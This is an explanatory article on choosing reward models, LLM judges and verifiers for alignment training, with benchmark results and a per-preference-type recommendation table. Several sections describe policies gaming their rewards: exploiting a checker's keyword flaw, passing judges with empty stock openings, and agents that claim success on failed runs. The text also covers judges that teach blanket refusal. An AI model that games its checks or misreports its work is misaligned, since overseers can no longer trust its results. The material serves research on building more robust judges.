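# Choosing reward models and judges for alignment training: which suit which kinds of preference

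## What reward models and judges do in training

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers during training. Developers use those scores to make the language model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to give answers like the low-scoring ones. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. "Judge" is a looser word for anything that does the scoring.

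Reward models and judges score a language model's answers late in its training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text, which leaves it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush's name and then a run of loosely related web text. Developers next teach the model to reply by training it on questions paired with good answers. But for many qualities, such as clarity or tact, nobody can write down the one ideal answer, while most people can say which of two answers is better. Reward models turn these judgments into a training signal.

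OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. Its developers tuned a model on roughly 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later recipes add stages and often replace human feedback with feedback from other models.

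### The training loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or more answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores every finished answer. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more probable. The updated policy answers the next batch, and a run may go through thousands of batches or more.

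In older reinforcement learning, the reward was a fixed part of the task. In Lambert's example, a thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, a rule that leaves little to dispute. A reward model, by contrast, is learned from data, so the policy learns its mistakes too.

For this reason most RLHF runs include a restraint. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start and measure how far the new policy's probabilities have moved away from it, using a quantity called the KL divergence. The policy then trains to maximise

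average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β is a number that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more room to chase reward. Without some limit, a policy can learn answers that score well and are not in fact good, which is over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

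Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The marks can come from people, another language model or a known correct answer (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). One prompt can supply many pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

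A pair shows which answer won but carries no score. The usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the probability of a win depend on the two scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

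If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A score of 3 is therefore meaningless on its own, and the raw scores of two different reward models are not on a common scale.

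Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the pairs. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 point, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore change its parameters the most. The loss doesn't depend on why the chosen answer was preferred, so if the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer as well as more accurate, the model may learn to reward length.

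### Four kinds of judge

Lambert's book includes the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose answer A gives the correct sum, 77, and answer B gives 78 because it counts 1 as a prime. Four kinds of judge would return something like the following, with scores invented for illustration.

| Kind of judge | Output |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B |
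| Generative reward model | A written critique ("B counts 1 as a prime; A lists all eight primes and adds them correctly"), then a score or a verdict for A |
| LLM judge | A short explanation in the format that its prompt asks for, then the letter A |
| Verifier | 1 for A and 0 for B |

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. A small added layer computes this number from the model's internal state at the last token. The model is usually trained with the Bradley-Terry procedure. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such models discriminative and lists as one of their weaknesses that they don't use the underlying model's ability to write.

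Developers train a generative reward model to write out a judgement before it gives a verdict, so a person can read the grounds for a score. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) acknowledges that this makes such models easier to interpret, but argues that existing generative verifiers still end in a yes or no, which gives the policy little to learn from when an answer is partly right.

A large language model (LLM) judge is a general model that works from instructions alone. A widely used prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, contains instructions to compare two answers on points such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. With other prompts, the judge gives scores. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent, an LLM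 judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

The distinction between these last two kinds is loose. Lambert treats them under one heading, while *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) lists them as separate families. The practical difference is that a team can correct a fault in a generative reward model by training it on new examples, but corrects one in an LLM judge by rewriting the prompt.

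A verifier checks an answer against a known solution, a test or a rule. For the prime-number prompt, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the answer and compare it with 77. For a programming task, the verifier runs the policy's code. A function that returns Fibonacci numbers, for instance, must return 55 for the input 10. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a verifier returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and needs no second model.

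A simple program can fail to recognize some correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions proofs, and mathematical answers that can be written in many equivalent ways. The verifier can instead be a model that reads the answer alongside the known solution. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, compares the two approaches on science and mathematics tasks over 450 training steps. It reports that model-based verifiers beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average.

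### Three uses of the scores

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. The policy does not change, although developers can then fine-tune it on the highest-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

In reinforcement learning, the two best-known algorithms update the policy by comparing each answer's score with an expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional model to predict the expected score, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, needs no such model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard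 deviation. If a verifier passes one answer in four, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer scores 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all four pass, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without using reward scores in the update. Before the update, the policy writes candidate answers, and the reward model labels one as chosen and another as rejected. The DPO loss then compares how much the policy has changed the probability of each answer relative to a frozen reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It can fall even while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further.

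These uses require different things from a judge. Best-of-N only needs the top-scoring answer to be good, and DPO only needs the judge to put two answers in the right order. PPO and GRPO also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a judge that orders answers well but spaces their scores erratically may work less well for them.

### What makes one answer better

A preference type is the basis for judging one answer better than another. Six types cover most of what training teams ask of a judge. The examples come from Malik and colleagues' test items, except the last, which is Lambert's.

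- Mathematics and code: a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the better answer calls it acute while the worse ones call it obtuse.
- Factuality: asked how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, a worse answer invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.
- Precise instructions: the user wants an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only the better answer supplies one each time.
- Safety: the user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the better answer declines.
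- Relevance: asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a worse answer describes the environmental damage.
- Taste: a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and one answer is blunt where the other is warm.

Some of these types leave little room for disagreement. A triangle with those angles is acute, and a program can count emojis. The tattoo gun prompt is more debatable because it depends on a policy about what a model should refuse, and sensible people may differ on matters of taste. One prompt can also involve several types. A good explanation of opportunity cost has to be accurate, complete and clear, and a judge has to combine all three into one verdict.

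### The choice for a training team

A team about to train a policy usually has prompts of all these types mixed together. Many recent pipelines use a single reward model for all of them, which is the simplest plan. Wu and Lu argue against this because no single reward model does best on every kind of task, and a policy trained against only one is more likely to exploit that model's particular flaws. A powerful general model might judge a wider range of tasks and judge them better, but querying it throughout a training run is too expensive.

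The other plan is to divide the work, as *Step 3.5 Flash* does. It uses verifiers for checkable tasks. For most of the rest, it uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and converts the score into a Bradley-Terry win rate. An LLM judge with a written rubric scores research reports. A team can also use two judges for the same answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines its LLM judge with a rule-based verifier, where one exists, weighting them nine to one.

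Splitting the scoring among several judges means running more models, handling scores on different scales, and deciding which prompts go to which judge. The team therefore has to work out which judge it can trust for each type of prompt it trains on, and whether a second or third judge improves the policy enough to justify the extra work.

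## Matching the kind of judge to the kind of preference

A judge can err by accepting a bad answer (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checking. They found that programs that match answers against a key err mostly by rejecting good answers, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting bad ones, with exceptions in both groups.

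Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the bad answers and rejects a share b of the good ones, at random. The average reward is then a for a bad answer and 1 − b for a good one, and the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the policy learns only from J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones has J = 0.85, which mostly slows learning. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below 0 training makes it worse. Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

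Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the pattern. In another experiment, a faulty arithmetic checker accepted wrong answers that contained the keyword "python". The policy's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. So for each preference type, it matters which way the judge errs and whether a policy could learn to trigger the error.

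### Mathematics and code

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the judge has to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on 500 problems. The checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. The LLM judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. One of the correct answers the checker rejected was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer of 448/15625.

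*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set. They also missed more correct answers as the model writing the answers got stronger, because the problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers that are harder to match. A verifier that is good enough at the start of a training run may therefore limit how much the policy improves later.

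Many of these misses are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran the results through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two settings of the same software library gave different results for half of them. In that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation, sometimes just a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. One of the other checkers also accepted some wrong answers because it tolerated a relative error of 0.01%. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted answers that were off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

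*TinyV* (2025) instead attributes false rejections mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. This is compatible with Xin's finding, since Xin's rewrites are artificial and don't occur in the proportions a real policy would produce.

An obvious fix is to run the program first and have a model recheck only the answers it rejects. When Huang and colleagues did this with a small general model, the trained policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. *TinyV* uses a small model built for rechecking. Gupta and Joshi report that it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each step take 6% longer. The gain depends on the kind of answer being checked. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports little difference between rule-based and model-based verifiers on DeepScaleR, a training set with many numerical answers, but a wide difference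 on a set whose answers are complex mathematical objects. Huang and colleagues' 2.3-point gain also came from DeepScaleR, so a team with mostly numerical answers should expect a modest gain at best.

Model-based verifiers are easier to fool. Some LLM judges will pass an answer that is just a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, such empty answers got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. A more accurate verifier can still be fooled. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier until it was clearly more accurate than the original model, but the policy then learned to exploit it. In the same kind of run, a verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning resisted exploitation.

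Code has the opposite problem, because a wrong program passes whenever the tests miss its fault. When researchers gave HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training code models, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But they do limited harm if the policy cannot find the gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's own training runs, weak tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems.

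Having a model write the missing tests is risky. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Looking for faults before training starts takes fewer resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Xin, 2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a verifier many altered or malformed answers, and then inspecting the cases where a permissive and a strict version of the verifier disagree. This procedure needs no human labels or specialised chips.

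### Factuality

A judge of factual accuracy has to contain the relevant fact or be able to look it up. The cricket answer with the invented "bat-smacking bonus" is fluent and on topic, so a judge that wasn't trained on the rules of cricket is unlikely to mark it down.

Judges without reference answers do worst where the policy most needs correcting. Gupta and Joshi cite results for one such verifier. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

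A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. References also help when the judge works from a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. In one medical study, policies trained on rubrics that drew on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a health benchmark, against 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without them. Another method uses no judge and rewards the policy according to the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after reasoning. On general questions, this reward separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. However, the method rewards correct answers too little when their wording differs from the reference.

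References can themselves be incomplete. When researchers in one study collected a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% turned out to be right.

A judge can search for facts when nobody has written a reference, or when the facts change from week to week. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model for a shopping agent on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. For each request, the judge writes a set of criteria with weights that add up to 1. It scores both candidate answers on every criterion and cites the product facts behind each score. A fixed formula then adds up the weighted scores to find the winner. During training, a separate verifier compares the judge's claims with the evidence and gives 1 for a supported assessment, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for an unsupported one. An extension lets the judge retrieve product information when a decisive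 fact is missing.

The 27-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer in 87.4% of pairs on the developers' own benchmark, about 7 points above the next-best judge. In a 14-day trial on Taobao, an agent trained with it raised user satisfaction by 2.33 percentage points. Neither result shows how much retrieval contributed, so the case for search rests less on measurement than on the fact that a judge cannot use its training data to check a price that changed yesterday.

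### Precise instructions

A program can count words or emojis exactly, and judges trained on general preferences are poor substitutes for one. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a scalar reward model of human preferences. Its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of general chat quality, rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. The developers think this is partly because the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints. Further training against a rule-based checker raised the IFEval score to 83.3%.

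The checker has a blind spot of its own. A bad summary of 200 words still satisfies the instruction to stay under 300, and in early runs that used the checker alone, general quality declined. For their dedicated reasoning models, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two signals:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer passes the checker, and 0 if it fails

Here z is the preference model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations from its group's average, and the sigmoid function maps it to between 0 and 1. A well-written answer that doesn't follow the instruction can never outscore a clumsy one that does, and among answers that follow it, the better-written one scores higher. With this reward, the 8-billion model lost only 3.6 points on ArenaHard.

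Programs can only check what someone has specified in code, so an instruction like "Write this for a ten-year-old" still needs a model to judge the response. Automatically generated instruction data also needs cleaning before use. Wang and colleagues kept only 40,000 of the 56,000 examples in one synthetic set.

### Safety

Safety rules differ from one developer to the next. A safety judge has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. It can fail by rewarding help with harm or by rewarding a needless refusal, and reducing one error tends to increase the other.

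A judge can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one kind of request. For example, a judge that always prefers the refusal scores 90% on a test set with nine harmful requests for every harmless one. It is wrong on every harmless request, and a policy trained against it would learn to refuse everything.

Small scalar models can do well on general safety tests. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, scored 95.7% on the safety part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers. That was higher than all three of the paper's own reasoning judges, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. On the harmlessness pairs of another benchmark, RMB, the largest reasoning judge scored 82.3% and the Skywork model 75.9%. One plausible reason is that a scalar model learns a fixed idea of what to refuse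 from its training pairs, and this idea fits some benchmarks better than others.

A team with its own safety rules is probably better off putting them in the prompt of an LLM judge or a generative reward model, because it can change the rules without collecting new pairs. But the rules themselves then become a source of error. Gupta and Joshi distinguish mistakes in applying a rubric from mistakes in the rubric itself, and a stronger judge fixes only the first kind. In a medical study they cite, a strong judge avoided the growing errors of a weak one, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A safety rubric that lists ten kinds of harmful help but omits needless refusal would have the same kind of flaw.

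### Relevance and taste

Scalar reward models can learn relevance if their training pairs contrast relevant answers with less relevant ones. For NVIDIA's reward model, Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite prompts so that they were slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the altered prompts, and its answers became the rejected answers to the original prompts. The chosen answers came from a weaker model, so the reward model could not succeed simply by favouring more polished writing.

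When a preference is a matter of taste, a judge has no fact or rule to check it against. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark built to isolate taste. It has 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The developers screened out texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, removed pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Guessing at random would score 50%.

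| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar models, average of four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, the best scalar model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best LLM judge in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |

Ying and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that judging taste may require written reasoning. They summarise the results as 81.8% for generative reward models against 52.7% for scalar ones, but the 81.8% belongs to one model in one language. The three generative models average about 65% over both languages. Two of the four scalar models, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Scores also vary widely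 between genres, but the samples are small. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests a test of about 11 pairs.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found no gap between the two designs. It collected 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit for training and another 2,480 for testing. Its scalar and generative models both reached 78%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model without special training, reached 73%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a generative judge that writes criteria for each prompt and then compares two texts, against about 78% for the best scalar-type models. Training on pairs that resemble the intended use seems to matter more than having the judge write out its reasoning. The Reddit votes behind the *LitBench* pairs reflect popularity and timing as well as taste.

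Individual readers also differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of the points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated how well each answer met the user's wishes from 1 to 5. The answers that followed the list averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

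The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. InternLM2-7B-reward, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, came close on society with 75.0%. None of the models that the researchers had fine-tuned for personalisation scored above 68%.

These numbers need careful reading because the judges in the main test saw nothing about the user, so they could do better than chance only where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people like. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones, and the top judge had written all the answers. The experiments with user information are more useful to a training team. Adding a user's raw history to the prompt made judges less accurate. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely wishes,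 accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score. Judges given the true list were almost always right. Judges can therefore apply a person's stated preferences but are bad at inferring them.

The benchmark is also only a rough guide to training results. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

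### Agent tasks

An agent that operates a computer produces a long record of screenshots, actions and comments, from which the judge must decide whether the agent finished the job. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 such records from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and mobile phones. Three people labelled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs failed. The judges read the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

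Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, just under the 90% that the researchers treat as a working minimum for training. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on the 284 hardest records. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that called every run a failure would have done about as well.

The most common error for all 27 judges was accepting unfinished work. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Qwen3-VL-30B, an extreme case, correctly classified 99.8% of the successful runs but only 46.3% of the failed ones. This seems to happen because judges rely on the agent's own account. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, while changing the selection of screenshots moved it by less than half a point. An agent that ends a failed run by announcing success will therefore often get the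 reward, and a policy in training could easily learn to do this.

Changing how the judge was run helped little. A majority vote of three top judges scored about one point higher than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same records. Repeating the same judgement with some randomness in the sampling changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

Cost is the other obstacle. One pass over the 1,019 records cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and a training run may need millions of judgements. Sun and colleagues trained two open judges on nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only those on which strong judges almost all agreed. The larger one reached 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard set, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the frontier models' cost. For some tasks, a program can inspect the final state of the machine, for instance to check whether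 a file exists with the right contents, and so doesn't need to rely on the agent's account. But developers have to write such a program for each task, and many open-ended tasks have no state that a program could check.

### When written reasoning repays its cost

A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer to score each answer. Xue and colleagues list RM-Bench scores that allow a rough comparison between the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which is scalar, and their own 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

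| Items | Scalar model, 8B | Reasoning judge, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| Code | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| Chat | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Easy items | 89.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard items | 46.6% | 59.5% |
| Average | 70.1% | 70.1% |

The two models also differ in base model and training data, so the table is only suggestive. Still, the reasoning judge did better on mathematics and hard items, and did worse on easy items by nearly as much.

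Xue and colleagues designed E-GRM to use reasoning only for the cases that need it. The model first produces five quick answers without reasoning. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of the problems needed no written reasoning. Reasoning on every problem took 3.4 seconds on average and gave 75.2% accuracy. Selective reasoning took 2.2 seconds and reached 78.4%, perhaps because long reasoning on a simple problem gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

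Agreement among quick answers measures consistency, and a biased judge can be consistently wrong. If a judge tends to accept agents' claims of success, five quick verdicts will probably all accept a claim that is false, and the method will skip the reasoning that might have helped.

The results on other types of preference agree with the table. Among the LLM judges that Ying and colleagues tested on creative writing, reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.08). In OSReward, extra thinking raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the strongest judge's by almost nothing. Written reasoning is worth using when working through the steps can expose an error, as in a hard calculation, but it helps much less when the verdict depends on taste or on information the judge doesn't have.

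### How laboratories divide the work

NVIDIA's developers train on one domain after another and change the reward each time. The first stage uses a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The second uses the instruction checker. In the third, a rule-based verifier gives 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one, with −1 if the reasoning switches language. In the fourth, code earns 1 only if it passes every test. The developers had already discarded problems whose tests covered too few unusual cases. The final stage trains on software engineering.

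One reason for the separation is speed. Checking a mathematical answer is orders of magnitude faster than running code, so the code would delay the mathematics in a mixed batch. Verifying one batch of code took 1,172 seconds until the developers ran the checks alongside other work, which cut the time to 416 seconds. The other reason is reliability. Wang and colleagues keep mathematics out of the preference stage because they trust a verifier more than the scalar model on those prompts. When they left the prompts in, the score on a 2025 competition benchmark dropped by 2%.

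Other laboratories divide the work differently. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained on prompts from many domains together. Alibaba's shopping judge is a single model that uses a new set of weighted criteria for each request. NVIDIA and *Step 3.5 Flash* both use a verifier wherever an answer can be checked. The evidence on mathematics and instructions supports that choice but gives less guidance on whether to train the domains in sequence or together.

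The table below gives a starting point for each type of preference. The evidence behind these choices is strongest for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and weakest for safety.

| Preference type | First choice of judge | Main failure | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rule-based verifier, with a small model to recheck rejections | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Run rewritten reference answers through it |
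| Code | Unit tests | Accept wrong code that the tests don't cover | Run known wrong solutions through them |
| Factuality | Model judge with a reference answer, or with search if there is none | Accepts fluent errors outside its knowledge | Plant false details in correct answers |
| Precise instructions | Program, combined with a preference score | Passes poor answers that obey the letter of the instruction | Read the passing answers with the lowest preference scores |
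| Safety | LLM judge or generative reward model with written rules | Rewards harmful help or needless refusal | Pair harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes and count the two errors separately |
| Relevance | Scalar reward model | Rewards a polished answer to a slightly different question | Swap in good answers to neighbouring prompts |
| Taste | Scalar or generative model trained on similar preferences | Falls towards chance on new genres and readers | Compare its choices with a few dozen from the intended readers |
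| Agent tasks | Program that inspects the final state, or a strong LLM judge if there is none | Accepts unfinished work | Give it failed runs that end with a claim of success |

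## How reward model benchmarks are built and scored

Once a team knows which kind of judge it wants for each type of preference, public benchmarks are the easiest way to narrow down the specific models. A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts with answers that its developers have marked as right or wrong, or better or worse. The judge being tested scores the answers, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right or better answer gets the highest score.

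Each benchmark item needs a prompt, a good answer, at least one bad answer, and some reason to trust the labels. Careless choices about any of these let a poor judge score well. If a strong model wrote the good answers and a weak model wrote the bad ones, a judge can pass by recognising the strong model's style. If the good answers are longer, it can pass by preferring longer answers.

*RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024 as the first benchmark of this kind, has both weaknesses in places. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts come from 23 subsets in four sections: 358 for chat, 456 for hard chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for mathematics and code. According to the leaderboard's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a strong model's answers in the easiest chat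 subset average 2,283 characters and a weak model's 646. The hard chat section partly corrects for this. In one of its subsets, the rejected answers respond to a different prompt and are more than twice as long as the chosen ones. The mathematics items pair a human's solution with a model's faulty one, so a judge could also succeed by telling human from machine writing. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and warned that many top models had trained on contaminated data.

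### The six domains of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built the 2025 successor from 1,865 prompts. They pruned these by hand from about 3,000 and checked that none overlapped with twenty common language model tests. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished queries that people typed to a chatbot, collected with consent through a project called WildChat. The answers come from 20 models and a few human writers. A wide pool matters because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

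| Domain | Items | Source of the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary errors and errors made on request | Two LLM judges must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Answers that break a stated constraint | Verifier functions, then a manual check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Ordinary errors | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply when they should not | Rubrics, then a manual check |
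| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | Manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers written for the purpose | Manual check |

For the factuality test, models answered each prompt either normally or with instructions to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the developers discarded the items on which the two judges disagreed, about 30% of the total. However, both judges can make the same mistake, and people only spot-checked the results. Reward models also caught ordinary errors less reliably than deliberate ones, so the test is probably somewhat easier than catching a policy's own mistakes.

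In the precise-instructions domain, the developers added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and used a program to find one answer that obeyed it and three that did not. All four answers come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. The developers also removed constraints that ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The domain therefore tests whether a judge notices a broken rule, but not how it would weigh a broken rule against better prose, a trade-off NVIDIA had to settle in its combined reward.

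For mathematics, several models each wrote five answers to a problem, and the most common result became the reference. A small Llama model then compared the answers with the reference. Because this comparison is unreliable, the developers checked every item themselves.

The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric for each category, people verified every item, and the developers left out categories on which opinions differ. Each item has one answer that at least partly declines and three that comply. A judge that always favoured refusals could therefore score close to 100%, so a team worried about needless refusals needs another test.

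For the focus items, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and answers to the new version served as wrong answers to the original. The environmental answer to the atomic bomb question is one example. NVIDIA used a similar method to make training pairs, so a reward model trained on such pairs may score unusually well in this domain.

### From scores to a percentage

In the first five domains, a judge gets an item right if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on a test that uses pairs, which leaves more room between chance and the best models. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

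Since the domains differ in size, one ties prompt moves the overall score almost five times as much as one focus prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads Malik and colleagues' table, scores 84.1% overall but would score 88.7% if every item counted equally. Scores on the small domains are also noisy. A judge's score of 40% on the 160 instruction items has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

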